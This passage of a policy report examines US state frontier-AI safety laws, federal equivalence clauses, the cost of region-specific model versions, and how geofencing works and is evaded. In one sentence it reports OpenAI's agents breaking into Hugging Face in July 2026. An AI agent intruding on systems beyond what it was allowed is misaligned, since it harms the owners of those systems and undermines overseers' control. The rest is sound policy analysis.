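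California and Illinois, meanwhile, want uniform rules within their own borders. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois act reserves the regulation of AI to the state. State legislators who reject Frazier's argument when Congress might use it to override them have accepted a similar argument for overriding their own cities and counties.

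### None of the three requires approval

No authority in these states has to judge a model safe before its developer releases it. In California and New York, a developer can meet the main publication duty by posting its report when it releases the model. The filing requirement in New York and Illinois comes closest to a licence, because no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file.

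New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to list the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but not test results. It gives the state's new AI office no power to reject a filing because officials think the model is dangerous. The requirement is limited to registration, which also lets the state charge developers for the cost of administering the act. A developer that fails to file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of the assessment it owes. A large developer could treat that penalty as a fee.

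The Illinois audit is not approval either. Each year, an outside auditor with no financial interest in the developer must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor does not judge whether the model is safe. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. A bad report would embarrass the company and could help the attorney general bring a case, but the model would stay on the market in the meantime.

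The laws do restrict release weakly, through limits that developers set for themselves. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks, so a company that voluntarily promised to withhold any model above a certain level of danger, and then released one, would be breaking state law. But the company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and a careful lawyer would probably advise it to promise less in the first place.

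CSIS illustrates the same gap with a case from April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public because the model was good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave access only to a limited set of vetted organisations. CSIS observes that no authority could have compelled that decision and that another company might have decided differently.

### How a federal standard can satisfy state law

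The three legislatures expected that Washington might act eventually. Each included a clause that lets developers follow a federal standard in place of some or all of the state's requirements. The clauses work in much the same way:

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its standards for reporting incidents must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to the state.
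2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to the agency.
3. The state then treats the developer as complying with the corresponding state duties, to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer falls short of the federal standard, it violates state law.
5. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or the federal standard stops qualifying.

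The clauses vary in how much they cover. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* points out that those in California and New York cover only incident reporting. A developer would still have to give both states its framework and its reports on new models. New York also requires the developer to send it copies of any federal incident reports at the same time as it files them. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole act, but the standard must also require independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires.

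Oddly, step 4 could turn non-binding federal advice into a legal duty that California would enforce. A guidance document can qualify if it merely "states" suitable standards, and a developer that opted into it would then have to follow it.

For now the clauses have little to apply to, because no comprehensive federal framework exists. The White House's voluntary accord with AI companies would probably not satisfy Illinois, which asks for a federal document that requires audits. State agencies also decide what counts as equivalent, and in California and New York they can choose not to designate a federal rule even if it qualifies. A developer therefore cannot rely on a new federal rule to relieve it of state duties unless Congress also preempts them.

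The clauses also do not help with differences between states. The states have created limited recognition between state and federal rules, but none between one state's rules and another's. A developer cannot satisfy Illinois law by showing that it complies with California's, however similar the two are. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would accept a developer's agreement to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. It would also cease to apply once federal rules overlapped with it.

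### Which measures spread and which failed

CSIS compared six state bills with the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators. Under all nine texts, the developer writes a safety framework, publishes it at least in redacted form, assesses the risks of its models and takes steps to reduce them. Nearly all also require security for weights and systems, and most protect whistleblowers, although New York's legislators removed that protection from the RAISE Act.

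The texts agree less about which models and dangers to cover. The EU's threshold for its heaviest duties is a tenth of the American states', and its officials can also designate smaller models. The EU also counts large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS found only three models above the states' threshold in May 2026 and about 15 between the two thresholds. The higher figure has probably risen since, given how many models developers have released, but at the time the choice of threshold determined whether most leading models were covered.

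The more ambitious American proposals failed or lost their strongest provisions. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have placed duties on computing cluster operators and auditors as well as developers. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models in the state, but legislators removed that provision. Under pressure from industry, legislators in California and New York also dropped mandatory outside evaluation from their bills. Illinois kept the requirement, and a pending Michigan bill still includes it.

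CSIS attributes the convergence to the people involved. The same few companies lobbied everywhere, state legislators coordinated, and some of the same researchers advised on both American and European texts. Once California had passed a version that industry could accept, New York and Massachusetts revised their bills to be closer to it. Companies were already taking some of the required measures.

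Given that history, the agreement shows which rules can pass, but it does not show that they prevent catastrophes. CSIS itself calls the shared measures a minimum common denominator. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and the state's emergency office does not have to start publishing incident summaries until January 2027. New York and Illinois adopted the same template before anyone could see how California's version had worked, so they were not learning from its results, as the idea of states as laboratories supposes.

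Other states are trying different approaches. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and CSIS reports that Virginia and Connecticut have enacted versions of independent verification, the approach behind Ball's plan for private certifiers. These laws will be more informative than another copy of SB 53, but they also give companies more differences to manage.

### Is there a patchwork?

Law firms have drawn opposite conclusions from the Illinois act. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act adds to an emerging patchwork of state laws. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three states' laws as "essentially a national framework".

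For frontier developers, Crowell's description is closer to the truth at present. A company can write one framework with enough detail for New York, publish it once, and report incidents to all three states within 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency. It must also add the Illinois audit and file ownership details in two states, which is extra work, but none of the duties prevents the company from carrying out another. The heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and no company has any duty unless it trains a model above a very high threshold, so the complaint that differing laws crush small businesses has little force here. Schruers and his colleague Megan Stokes take their examples of conflict from age verification, chatbots, education and therapy, where state laws do differ more.

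Convergence does not answer Frazier's objection about consent, though, and may even strengthen it. Dougherty (2026), reporting on the Illinois signing for Capitol News Illinois, says that lawmakers wanted a state-driven national standard and put the three states' share of the American AI market at roughly 40 per cent. Residents of the other 47 states had no vote on that standard. The imposition on them is small, since the terms are mostly publishing and reporting requirements, and people in Ohio can read the published frameworks too. But the same market power would let the three states set much stricter terms for the whole country.

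The statutes do not require the states to keep their rules aligned with one another. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, taking federal definitions into account. New York's AI office can add reporting and publication requirements by rule, without returning to the legislature. Illinois will collect its own recommendations.

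Politics may also make state laws diverge. Companies found the present template tolerable, which helps explain why it spread, but legislators shaped most of it before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in the November elections, and suggest that states may move faster than Congress. A legislature that wanted to go beyond disclosure could revive the duty not to deploy that New York dropped, or require government approval.

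Experience with current state laws would be a poor guide to how state approval regimes would interact. When states differ over disclosure, a developer can satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest rule on each point. This also works for safety standards if one model can pass every state's test. It fails when one state refuses a model that another has approved, because more paperwork won't reverse the refusal. If New York refused a model that California had approved, the developer would have to withhold it from New Yorkers, withhold it from everyone, or offer New York a version its officials would accept. If withholding it from everyone were the only practical choice, New York would be deciding for the whole country, as Frazier fears. But if the developer could easily supply a separate version or keep the service out of one state, New York could be much stricter without imposing its choice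 on anyone else.

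## Can one model be kept in different versions for different jurisdictions?

Developers already offer individual models in several versions, usually by changing what surrounds the weights. Keeping different versions for different jurisdictions is called version forking. Its cost depends mostly on how early in production the versions diverge, because the developer has to repeat every later step for each version. Adding a filter for New York would take modest engineering work, but a separate pretraining run for the state would take months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Frazier's warning that state rules would force developers to train separate models therefore applies to some rules much more than others.

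### What a local rule would change

A hosted service has roughly six layers that a local rule might affect.

| Layer | Example of a local rule | What a second version takes | Can the change stay in one place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No training on certain books | A new training run, and every step after it | Yes, if the developer hosts both sets of weights |
| Fine-tuning | Decline certain subjects, or follow a school curriculum | Further training from shared weights, and new tests | Yes, until someone publishes the weights |
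| System instructions | Tell users that they are talking to a machine | A few lines of text | Yes |
| Input and output filters | Block a category of content | A separate program, and people to maintain it | Yes |
| Tools and reasoning time | No purchases without the user's consent | Different settings | Yes, but an agent's actions can have effects elsewhere |
| Account rules | Check users' ages or identities | Checks and records | Yes |

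System instructions are text the service adds before a conversation, usually hidden from the user, to set the model's role and limits. Every "yes" in the last column assumes that the service can tell where its users are, but it sometimes gets this wrong.

Pretraining is the hardest layer to adapt, because nobody can reliably remove a document from a trained model's weights. It is also a poor place to control a model's output. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* that the training data is too large for developers to exclude everything objectionable, and that a model can produce forbidden content even in reply to a harmless question.

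Fine-tuning costs much less because it starts from finished weights. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a set of economic scenarios, puts the cost of bringing an open model up to the level of the previous frontier at tens of millions of dollars and falling. Teaching a model to decline a few more subjects takes far less work. But the cost stays low only if the local training comes last. If a rule affected an earlier stage of fine-tuning, the developer would have to return to an older copy of the weights and redo every later stage. Forks of this kind will get more expensive if more of a model's ability comes from the stages after pretraining, as Caputo expected in 2025.

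Changing the other layers does not alter the weights. A developer can serve users in Paris and Chicago with the same model but use different instructions, filters and tools for each city. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model in use, and finds that commercial providers already run the underlying technology for 15 of them. The ratings assume that the company wants to comply and that users are at most moderately skilled.

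Even the settings can greatly change what a model can do. In an example from Ansari, a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts and reasons for longer. A state could therefore ask for a weaker version by limiting reasoning time, without the developer having to retrain the model. But the limit would not protect the state's residents from someone elsewhere who used the stronger version against them.

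### The price of a second training run

Recent estimates are consistent with Frazier's figure of about a billion dollars for two frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that training programmes for this year's frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and projects that single runs will pass a billion by 2027. The scenarios in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* assume about $1.5 billion for a frontier run in 2026.

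A second version would not double a developer's research spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, much of which two versions could share. Final runs accounted for about 23 per cent of this spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies.

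The largest companies could afford a second run. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. An extra run costing $1 billion would have been about a sixth of that. Anthropic could not afford fifty such runs, which would cost $50 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its entire spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year, based on the third quarter. MiniMax, which spent $141 million on research compute in a year, could not afford a single $1 billion run.

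Both money and chips are constraints. Anthropic's filing says customers want more compute than the company has, so a second training run lasting several months would probably leave it with less compute to sell.

### Which rules would force separate training

Frazier's argument fits well with a ban on training with certain material, such as copyrighted books or papers on dangerous viruses. If one state applied the ban to every model offered there, a developer would have to train a second model, leave the state, or drop the material for everyone.

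A state might also require that a model be unable to help with some task, not just that it refuse. This would be reasonable if officials feared theft of the weights, since a thief would get them without the filters. The developer might then have to change the training data. A separate version for New York might therefore be cheap if its officials worried only about ordinary customers, because filters could be enough, but not if they worried about theft.

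Keeping a second version would not confine the effects of a state's rules on the training run itself. If a state imposed a waiting period or required clearance before training, as Salvador proposes at the federal level, customers everywhere would wait for the same run. Rules on testing inside the company have a similar reach, because there are no customers to separate by location. Frazier mentions altered training schedules as one of the burdens of state law, and his argument seems strongest here.

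Developers can meet most state requirements so far without a second training run. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois require documents and reports, plus an audit in Illinois. If a state wanted chatbots to show a warning or refuse certain requests from children, the developer could use system instructions, filters and account rules.

Developers may still choose to keep a single version. Each additional version needs its own tests, documentation and support, and it may be simpler to give everyone the one that the strictest large state will accept. Texans would then use a model shaped by Californian law because the developer found it convenient, even though it could have offered them another. Frazier's objection about consent would still apply, but his claim that the developer had no choice would not.

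### Regional versions that already exist

OpenAI has been preparing versions of ChatGPT for particular countries. In February, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was working with G42, an AI conglomerate, to fine-tune a version for the United Arab Emirates government. OpenAI chose fine-tuning because retraining would have been too expensive. The version was to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on it said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI also planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT there and to notify users whenever Emirati law blocked an answer. The UAE would therefore have one version with different weights and another with different filters or instructions.

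The same day, OpenAI published its rules for such versions in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). Under these rules, a local version may change language and tone but not the substance or balance of facts, and it must tell users what kind of information the law has removed and why. The document also describes a pilot for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. The promise about facts applies to products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers, so it may not cover a version built for a government.

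A developer can offer different versions of one model without dividing them by jurisdiction. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, is the same model as Mythos 5 with different safeguards. Gizmodo's *How Much Does It (Really) Cost to Use Claude Fable* calls it a "dialed-down version" of Mythos.

China provides the most evidence on how versions differ, because its content rules are strict and several of its developers also publish weights. Ablove and colleagues tested the chatbots of Baidu, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and Alibaba in March 2025. They asked 80 sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and inspected the traffic between browser and server to see where blocking took place. The services blocked some questions outright and stopped some replies after a web search or partway through the answer. They blocked questions very consistently, but answers much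 less so. In some cases nearly the whole answer reached the user's computer before an error message replaced it. The open-weight equivalents have none of these filters. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) observed a similar filter at Moonshot, whose programming interface rejected 55 of 200 prompts critical of China, separately from any refusal by the model.

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, compared DeepSeek's online service with a copy on their own server. They classed evasive, incomplete or heavily qualified answers as soft moderation, and found it in 26.8 per cent of online answers and 23.2 per cent of offline ones. Their abstract reports the reverse, but their other results also suggest that the online service is stricter. On questions about religion in China, it moderated 41.4 per cent of answers, against about 24 per cent offline.

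Some of the restrictions appear to be in the weights. According to research summarised in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek's R1 avoided politically charged questions in several languages, and so did models trained on its output. Yet *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers to 100 questions on China diverged from those of a mostly Western group of models, while answers from a copy hosted by Amazon did not. Amazon's copy may have had different weights or instructions, or the two studies may have measured different things. Alibaba's QwQ-32B seems to have far fewer restrictions in its weights, since *R1dacted* (2025) counted 13 clear refusals in 10,030 sensitive prompts, though this excludes evasive answers.

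Evidence that services treat users differently by country is weaker. Ablove and colleagues found no difference in how the Chinese services blocked questions in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, but they did not compare these places with mainland China. Lipphardt and colleagues queried models from 12 countries and found differences. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than half of its answers to a set of German political statements when the request came from India, compared with about 35 per cent from Germany and 29 per cent from Brazil. Lipphardt and colleagues could not identify the cause, and they did not repeat their questions, even though a model can answer the same question differently each time.

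### Why approval of one version may not cover another

An authority that approved "DeepSeek R1" based on one deployment might have known little about how another would behave. This problem is worse when versions have different weights, because a little training can change a model's answers substantially. In an experiment described by Fortune (2026), researchers gave a model extra training on 64,000 examples scripted by the Chinese state, and its description of China changed from an autocracy to democratic.

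If two versions differ only in that one has an extra filter, approval of the looser version could reasonably cover the stricter one, because the filter can block useful information but can't give the model new dangerous abilities. An authority learns much less about the looser version from approving the stricter one. If the versions differ by fine-tuning, approval of the looser one can't be assumed to cover the stricter one either, because training meant to make a model more cautious about one subject may change how it handles others.

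A second authority has another reason to run its own tests, even on an identical version, because a model's answers can vary by language. Lipphardt and colleagues found soft moderation in 14.3 per cent of cases in German and 24.9 per cent in Zulu. Fortune reports that researchers put the same political questions to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in Chinese and English, and that the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8 per cent of the time. Tests in English could miss both differences.

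### How other regulators deal with changes

US aviation rules classify changes to an approved design by their effect. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that matters to airworthiness, and the FAA has a simplified procedure for it. Every other change is major. The type certificate's holder can apply to amend it. Another firm, such as one that converts passenger aircraft to carry freight, needs a supplemental type certificate for its modification. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to examine substantially the whole design again, the applicant needs a new type certificate.

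A supplemental certificate for regional versions would leave the original approval in place and require whoever adapted the model to show only that the change was safe and had not compromised the rest. This is attractive, but it requires knowing what the change affects. An aircraft engineer can often trace the effects of fitting a cargo door, whereas further training can adjust weights throughout a network, with effects that nobody can reliably trace. Mistakes happen even in aviation. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX by amending a type certificate that dated from the 1960s, and investigators later found that Boeing had made faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond to its new flight-control software.

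The FDA can approve some changes to medical device software before the manufacturer makes them. Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in 2022. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the intended changes, sets out how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA's guidance allows for local adaptation, so the same product may come to differ from one hospital to another.

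A plan of this kind could cover regional versions of a foundation model but would be harder to write. Software that looks for tumours in X-rays has a defined task and an error rate the manufacturer can measure. A foundation model has too many uses for a similar list. An authority could instead approve changes by type, allowing new filters and languages in advance but requiring a fresh review for any update that raised the model's score on tests of dangerous capabilities. The developer would have to run those tests after every update, and the authority would have to trust the results or check a sample.

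### An illustration with two authorities

Advance approval matters more when several authorities review the same model. Suppose a developer finishes a new version every 45 days and each authority takes 30 days to review it. The developer submits each version immediately and retires it when the next is finished.

| Arrangement | When the version has every approval | Approved use before the next version |
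|---|---|---|
| One authority | Day 30 | 15 days |
| Two authorities, one after the other | Day 60 | None |
| Two authorities at the same time | Day 30 | 15 days |
| Two authorities that have already approved this type of change | Day 0 | 45 days |

If the two reviews run in sequence, the developer replaces every version 15 days before the second authority would have approved it. People in the second jurisdiction never get to use the model, even though neither authority has rejected a version.

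The developer could avoid this by keeping each approved version in service until the next one clears. People would always have a model, but an older one. The version in use would be between 30 and 75 days old with one authority, and between 60 and 105 with two in sequence. Security fixes would be just as late unless the authorities made an exception for them.

Parallel review brings the wait back to 30 days if both authorities accept the same version. If the second authority demands a change on day 30, the developer can send the altered version back to the first and wait until day 60, but by then that version will be out of date. Or the developer can fork the model, offering the original in the first jurisdiction and seeking approval for the altered version in the second. Forking protects people in the first jurisdiction from the delay, but the developer must maintain and submit two versions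 from then on.

Approving a range of changes helps more than parallel review. Suppose three of every four updates fall within the range and the fourth needs a parallel review. Over 180 days, both jurisdictions would have the current version for 150 days, compared with 60 days if every update needed a review. Real developers may update more often. At the almost weekly pace Ball described in 2025, no 30-day review would finish before the next update, so nearly all updates would have to fall within an approved range.

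### When someone else changes the model

Companies other than the developer can also make regional versions, and a government then has to decide who is responsible for them. In the EU, the AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the cutoff would be 10²⁵. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the Act's threshold for that class of model, which is 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk.

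Few regional versions will approach this threshold. A third of the estimated cost of training Grok 4 is more than $160 million, and the Commission acknowledged that few modifications would qualify at the time. Changes the original developer makes after pretraining count as part of the same model, so if OpenAI fine-tuned ChatGPT for Estonia, it would remain the provider. A local company that made similar changes would almost certainly not become a model provider, though it might have duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems.

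The Commission's test sensibly avoids imposing a model developer's duties on every firm that customises a chatbot. But like the cost threshold in California's S.B. 1047, it would be a bad way to decide whether an approval still holds, because it measures the amount of training, not its effect.

### Open weights

Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, it can't control how many versions exist. Anyone with the necessary skill and computing power can fine-tune the model and publish the result without prior approval from any authority, and others can then modify that version. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says uploads to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, have tripled since 2023.

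*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) observes that restrictions built into a model's weights, unlike a provider's filters, go wherever the model goes, including into fine-tuned copies. If a developer trained an open model to satisfy Chinese censors, a user in Brazil would get the same restrictions unless someone trained them away.

An approval regime would be more workable if it examined the original model on the assumption that people will modify it, rather than requiring the maker of every derivative to apply for permission. There would be far too many applicants, some of them anonymous or abroad. The examiners would remove the original model's refusals, train it further on dangerous subjects, and approve publication only if the result was still acceptable. They would have to assume how much the people modifying the model could spend, and that assumption would date quickly if the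 cost of improving open models falls from tens of millions of dollars towards single-digit millions, as *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* expects.

Governments would keep some control over companies that host open models, as Amazon does with R1, and could require them to add filters or offer only certain versions. They would have much less control over people who run a model on their own equipment, which Albergotti points out can now be a smartphone.

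## Can a service be confined to the places where it is approved?

If developers could reliably keep a hosted model out of New York, New York could refuse to approve it without deciding whether people elsewhere could use it. Developers would block access there using geolocation, which estimates where a user is, and geofencing, which allows or refuses service based on that estimate. Companies can usually tell which country a user is in, but they are much worse at identifying the US state, and many people who want to get around a geofence succeed. How much these failures matter depends on the harm New York is trying to prevent.

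### How a service estimates location

A device that requests a web page has to supply an internet address to receive the reply. Network operators hold these addresses in blocks, and specialist companies sell databases that match each block to a place. *Report from the IAB Workshop on IP Address Geolocation* (Iyengar, Livingood and Pauly, 2026) summarises a discussion of this system's weaknesses convened by the Internet Architecture Board, which considers the internet's long-term design. Internet addresses were not designed to indicate physical places. People in different cities can share one, and after a company sells a block to a buyer on another continent, some databases keep the old location for weeks or months. If a database lacks detail for an address, it may default to the middle of the country or state, which is how millions of addresses were matched to a farm in Kansas.

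Phones and computers can also work out their own position from satellites, Wi-Fi networks and mobile masts. This position is far more precise, but apps normally need the user's permission to see it. Callejo, Gramaglia and colleagues (2021), in *A deep dive into the accuracy of IP Geolocation Databases*, studied automated requests that offer advertisers space on people's screens in Spain, France and Britain. Only 18 per cent carried a location from the device, while 52 per cent carried an estimate based on the internet address.

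A service can also check payment details and identity documents, though these are better evidence of where customers live than of where they are.

| Signal | What it shows | Cost to the company | Cost to the user's privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Roughly where the connection joins the public internet | Low; some databases are free | The lookup happens without consent |
| Device location | Where the phone or computer is | Users who refuse permission | Reveals precise movements |
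| Payment details | The billing address | Low for paying customers, but free users have none | Links the account to a bank customer |
| Identity check | Who the user is, and sometimes a home address | A charge for each check, and lost custom | Links the account to a legal name |

Paid address databases are not much more accurate than free ones. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) compared one vendor's free and commercial databases and found median errors of 19 and 17 kilometres, respectively. On mobile networks, the median error was 186 kilometres for both.

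Identity checks also seem affordable. Age checks often use the same documents and cards, and the *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, describes their direct costs as "not prohibitively high". Pornography sites lost more from the fall in traffic after they introduced checks than they spent on the checks themselves, especially if they relied on advertising.

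The loss of privacy is harder to reduce. Bluesky, a social network, blocked Mississippi in August 2025 because of the state's age-verification law. It later readmitted adults who submitted a photo ID or used a credit card, and according to Mississippi Free Press' *Bluesky is back for Mississippi adults*, they also had to give their names, birthdays and addresses. An AI company that did the same could link a user's legal name to all their questions about an illness or a divorce.

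Legislators also need to define what counts as being in the state. If someone lives in New Jersey and works in Manhattan, their phone's location would place them in New York every weekday, but their bank records would still list them in New Jersey. Goldsmith and Volokh, in *State Regulation of Online Behavior*, focus on where users appear to be, because they consider residence impractical to determine. That approach is workable, but it would give a New Yorker on holiday in Florida access to a model that New York had refused. Location signals also don't establish nationality, so they would not have been enough to apply the June 2026 order that kept foreign nationals off two Anthropic models.

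### Countries are easier to identify than states

Nabi and colleagues tested four leading geolocation databases against 37,302 observations from 175 countries. The observations came from measuring devices whose operators had reported their position and from schools with known coordinates. Each database put fewer than 1 per cent of the observations in the wrong country. The mistakes were concentrated in certain pairs of countries, often neighbours such as Germany and France, though two databases placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States.

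A geofence around a country can therefore be accurate for people who are not trying to evade it, but one around a state or region is less reliable. Callejo and colleagues compared two commercial databases with more than 2 billion location readings taken from phones and tablets in Spain, France and Great Britain in September 2020. Both databases identified the country correctly. At the next level down (autonomous communities in Spain and regions in France), they were wrong for roughly a third or more of the readings. On mobile connections they were right only about half the time, except in Great Britain, where the units at this level are whole nations such as Scotland.

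In *Geolocation accuracy*, MaxMind estimates that its lookups of US IP addresses are 99.8 per cent accurate by country and around 80 per cent accurate by state. The company has an interest in reporting high accuracy, but Callejo and colleagues found that its published results for the three countries they studied agreed well with their own. If the state estimate is right, a lookup places about one American user in five in the wrong state.

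Mobile networks cause much of the location error, because an operator may route traffic from a wide area through one gateway. The median error in Nabi and colleagues' tests was 3 to 16 kilometres on fixed networks and 179 to 207 on mobile ones. An error of 200 kilometres would probably still place a user in central Texas within the state, but it could place a user in Philadelphia in New York or Maryland. The error may be smaller on American mobile networks, because most of the mobile observations probably came from schools in poorer countries, where the databases are generally less accurate. But the researchers also excluded addresses that appeared at several sites, which removed some of the hardest cases.

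When Bluesky blocked Mississippi, some people in other states also lost access because their mobile operators routed their traffic through servers there, according to Dataconomy's *Bluesky blocks access in Mississippi over HB 1126 law* (2025). The company said it was updating its location detection to fix some of the errors.

### Gambling companies fence off states

Online gambling is the best evidence that a company can locate its users more reliably than an address lookup can. Whether a bet is legal depends on where the player is, so regulators require operators to do more than guess the location. Goldsmith and Volokh cite a 2021 agreement between Florida and the Seminole Tribe that requires geofencing to prevent bets by players outside the state, and New Jersey requires operators to install "advanced geo-location software and controls". Operators typically ask the player's device for its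 location and refuse the bet if they cannot establish it.

These rules show that companies can run a profitable service restricted to certain states, but not how often the location checks are wrong. Unlike most AI services, gambling operators need a licence, which they can lose, and have to know who their customers are in order to pay them. Players have a reason to accept the checks because they want their winnings, while someone who wants help with a cover letter may go to another chatbot.

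An approval authority could still use the method for the riskiest features. A developer might rely on internet addresses to locate users for ordinary conversation, but require device location and an identity check before letting someone use a model's most powerful tools for finding software vulnerabilities. Fewer people would need those tools, and many of them would be professionals whose employers could vouch for them.

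### What people do when a service blocks their state

Gambling rules show what a company can demand of people who want to comply, while age-verification laws provide evidence about people who would rather not. Since 2023, 25 US states have required pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. In most of these states, Pornhub, the largest such site, responded by using internet addresses to block everyone who appeared to be there, including adults. Its response is therefore a useful test of simple location-based blocking at the state level.

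In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) studied the browsing of a panel of about 550,000 US internet users between 2022 and 2024. They compared devices in states where Pornhub had blocked access with devices in other states, before and after each block. The company that ran the panel had its own records of roughly where each device was based, so the researchers could still count visits by people who were concealing their location.

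Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites, about 50 were on sites that never complied. Users kept spending another 30 on complying sites by concealing their location, moved 10 to sites that ignored the law, and gave up the last 10. The effects were stable over the two months the researchers followed. Viewing time on Pornhub after the block was 46 per cent of its earlier level.

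Brown and colleagues could not directly observe whether anyone was concealing a location. They inferred it from continued visits, and a little of that time may have been spent reading the block notice. The panel also left out minors and private browsing, and 87 per cent of its devices were desktop computers. These limits make the exact share uncertain, but the error would have to be very large for Pornhub's block to have been effective.

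*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern using a different method. It used Google search data to compare each state that had passed an age-verification law with a weighted combination of states that had not. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main complying site were down 51 per cent. Searches for a large non-complying rival were up 48.1 per cent, and searches for services that can conceal a user's location were up 23.6 per cent. Searches are only a proxy for use, and Google assigns them to states by internet address, so a state's count would miss anyone already concealing their location.

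Britain has a national law, enforced by age checks since July 2025. According to Ofcom figures in The Independent, the number of people using location-concealing services each day rose from about 650,000 to a peak of over 1.4 million that August, then fell to 900,000 by November. The figures do not distinguish children from adults. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), commissioned by the British government, surveyed 2,299 people aged 11 to 17. Ten per cent said they had got past an age check by changing their apparent location, and 53 per cent said they had deliberately picked a website, app or game because it had no check or an easy one. Children may falsely deny or falsely claim such behaviour.

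Ofcom is more positive. It counted over 69 million completed age checks at 32 services in the second half of 2025, and the ten most popular pornography sites now all check ages. Yet almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no checks. So in both countries, services that ignored the law weakened it, as did users who evaded it.

An AI approval regime should lead to less evasion than these age laws did. If a state refused to approve one model, its residents could legally switch to an approved rival, whereas the age laws covered a whole category of site. Most employers would probably comply. There are also few frontier developers, and the American ones have offices and assets that courts can reach, while the two largest non-complying pornography sites belong to a Czech company. But the better the refused model was than its approved rivals, the more reason people would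 have to seek it out. Foreign services and open models could also give people a way around the regime, as non-complying sites did under the age laws.

### AI services in places where they are not on offer

Leading American developers already restrict their services by country. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, but both have reported finding users there. In its public reports on misuse, OpenAI describes closing accounts that it linked to people in China and North Korea. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in order to train their own.

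These disclosures cover only what the developers detected, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of users in unserved countries gets through. They do show that a low error rate guarantees little. A database may place more than 99 per cent of ordinary connections in the right country and still be of little use against an organisation with the money and motive to disguise its location.

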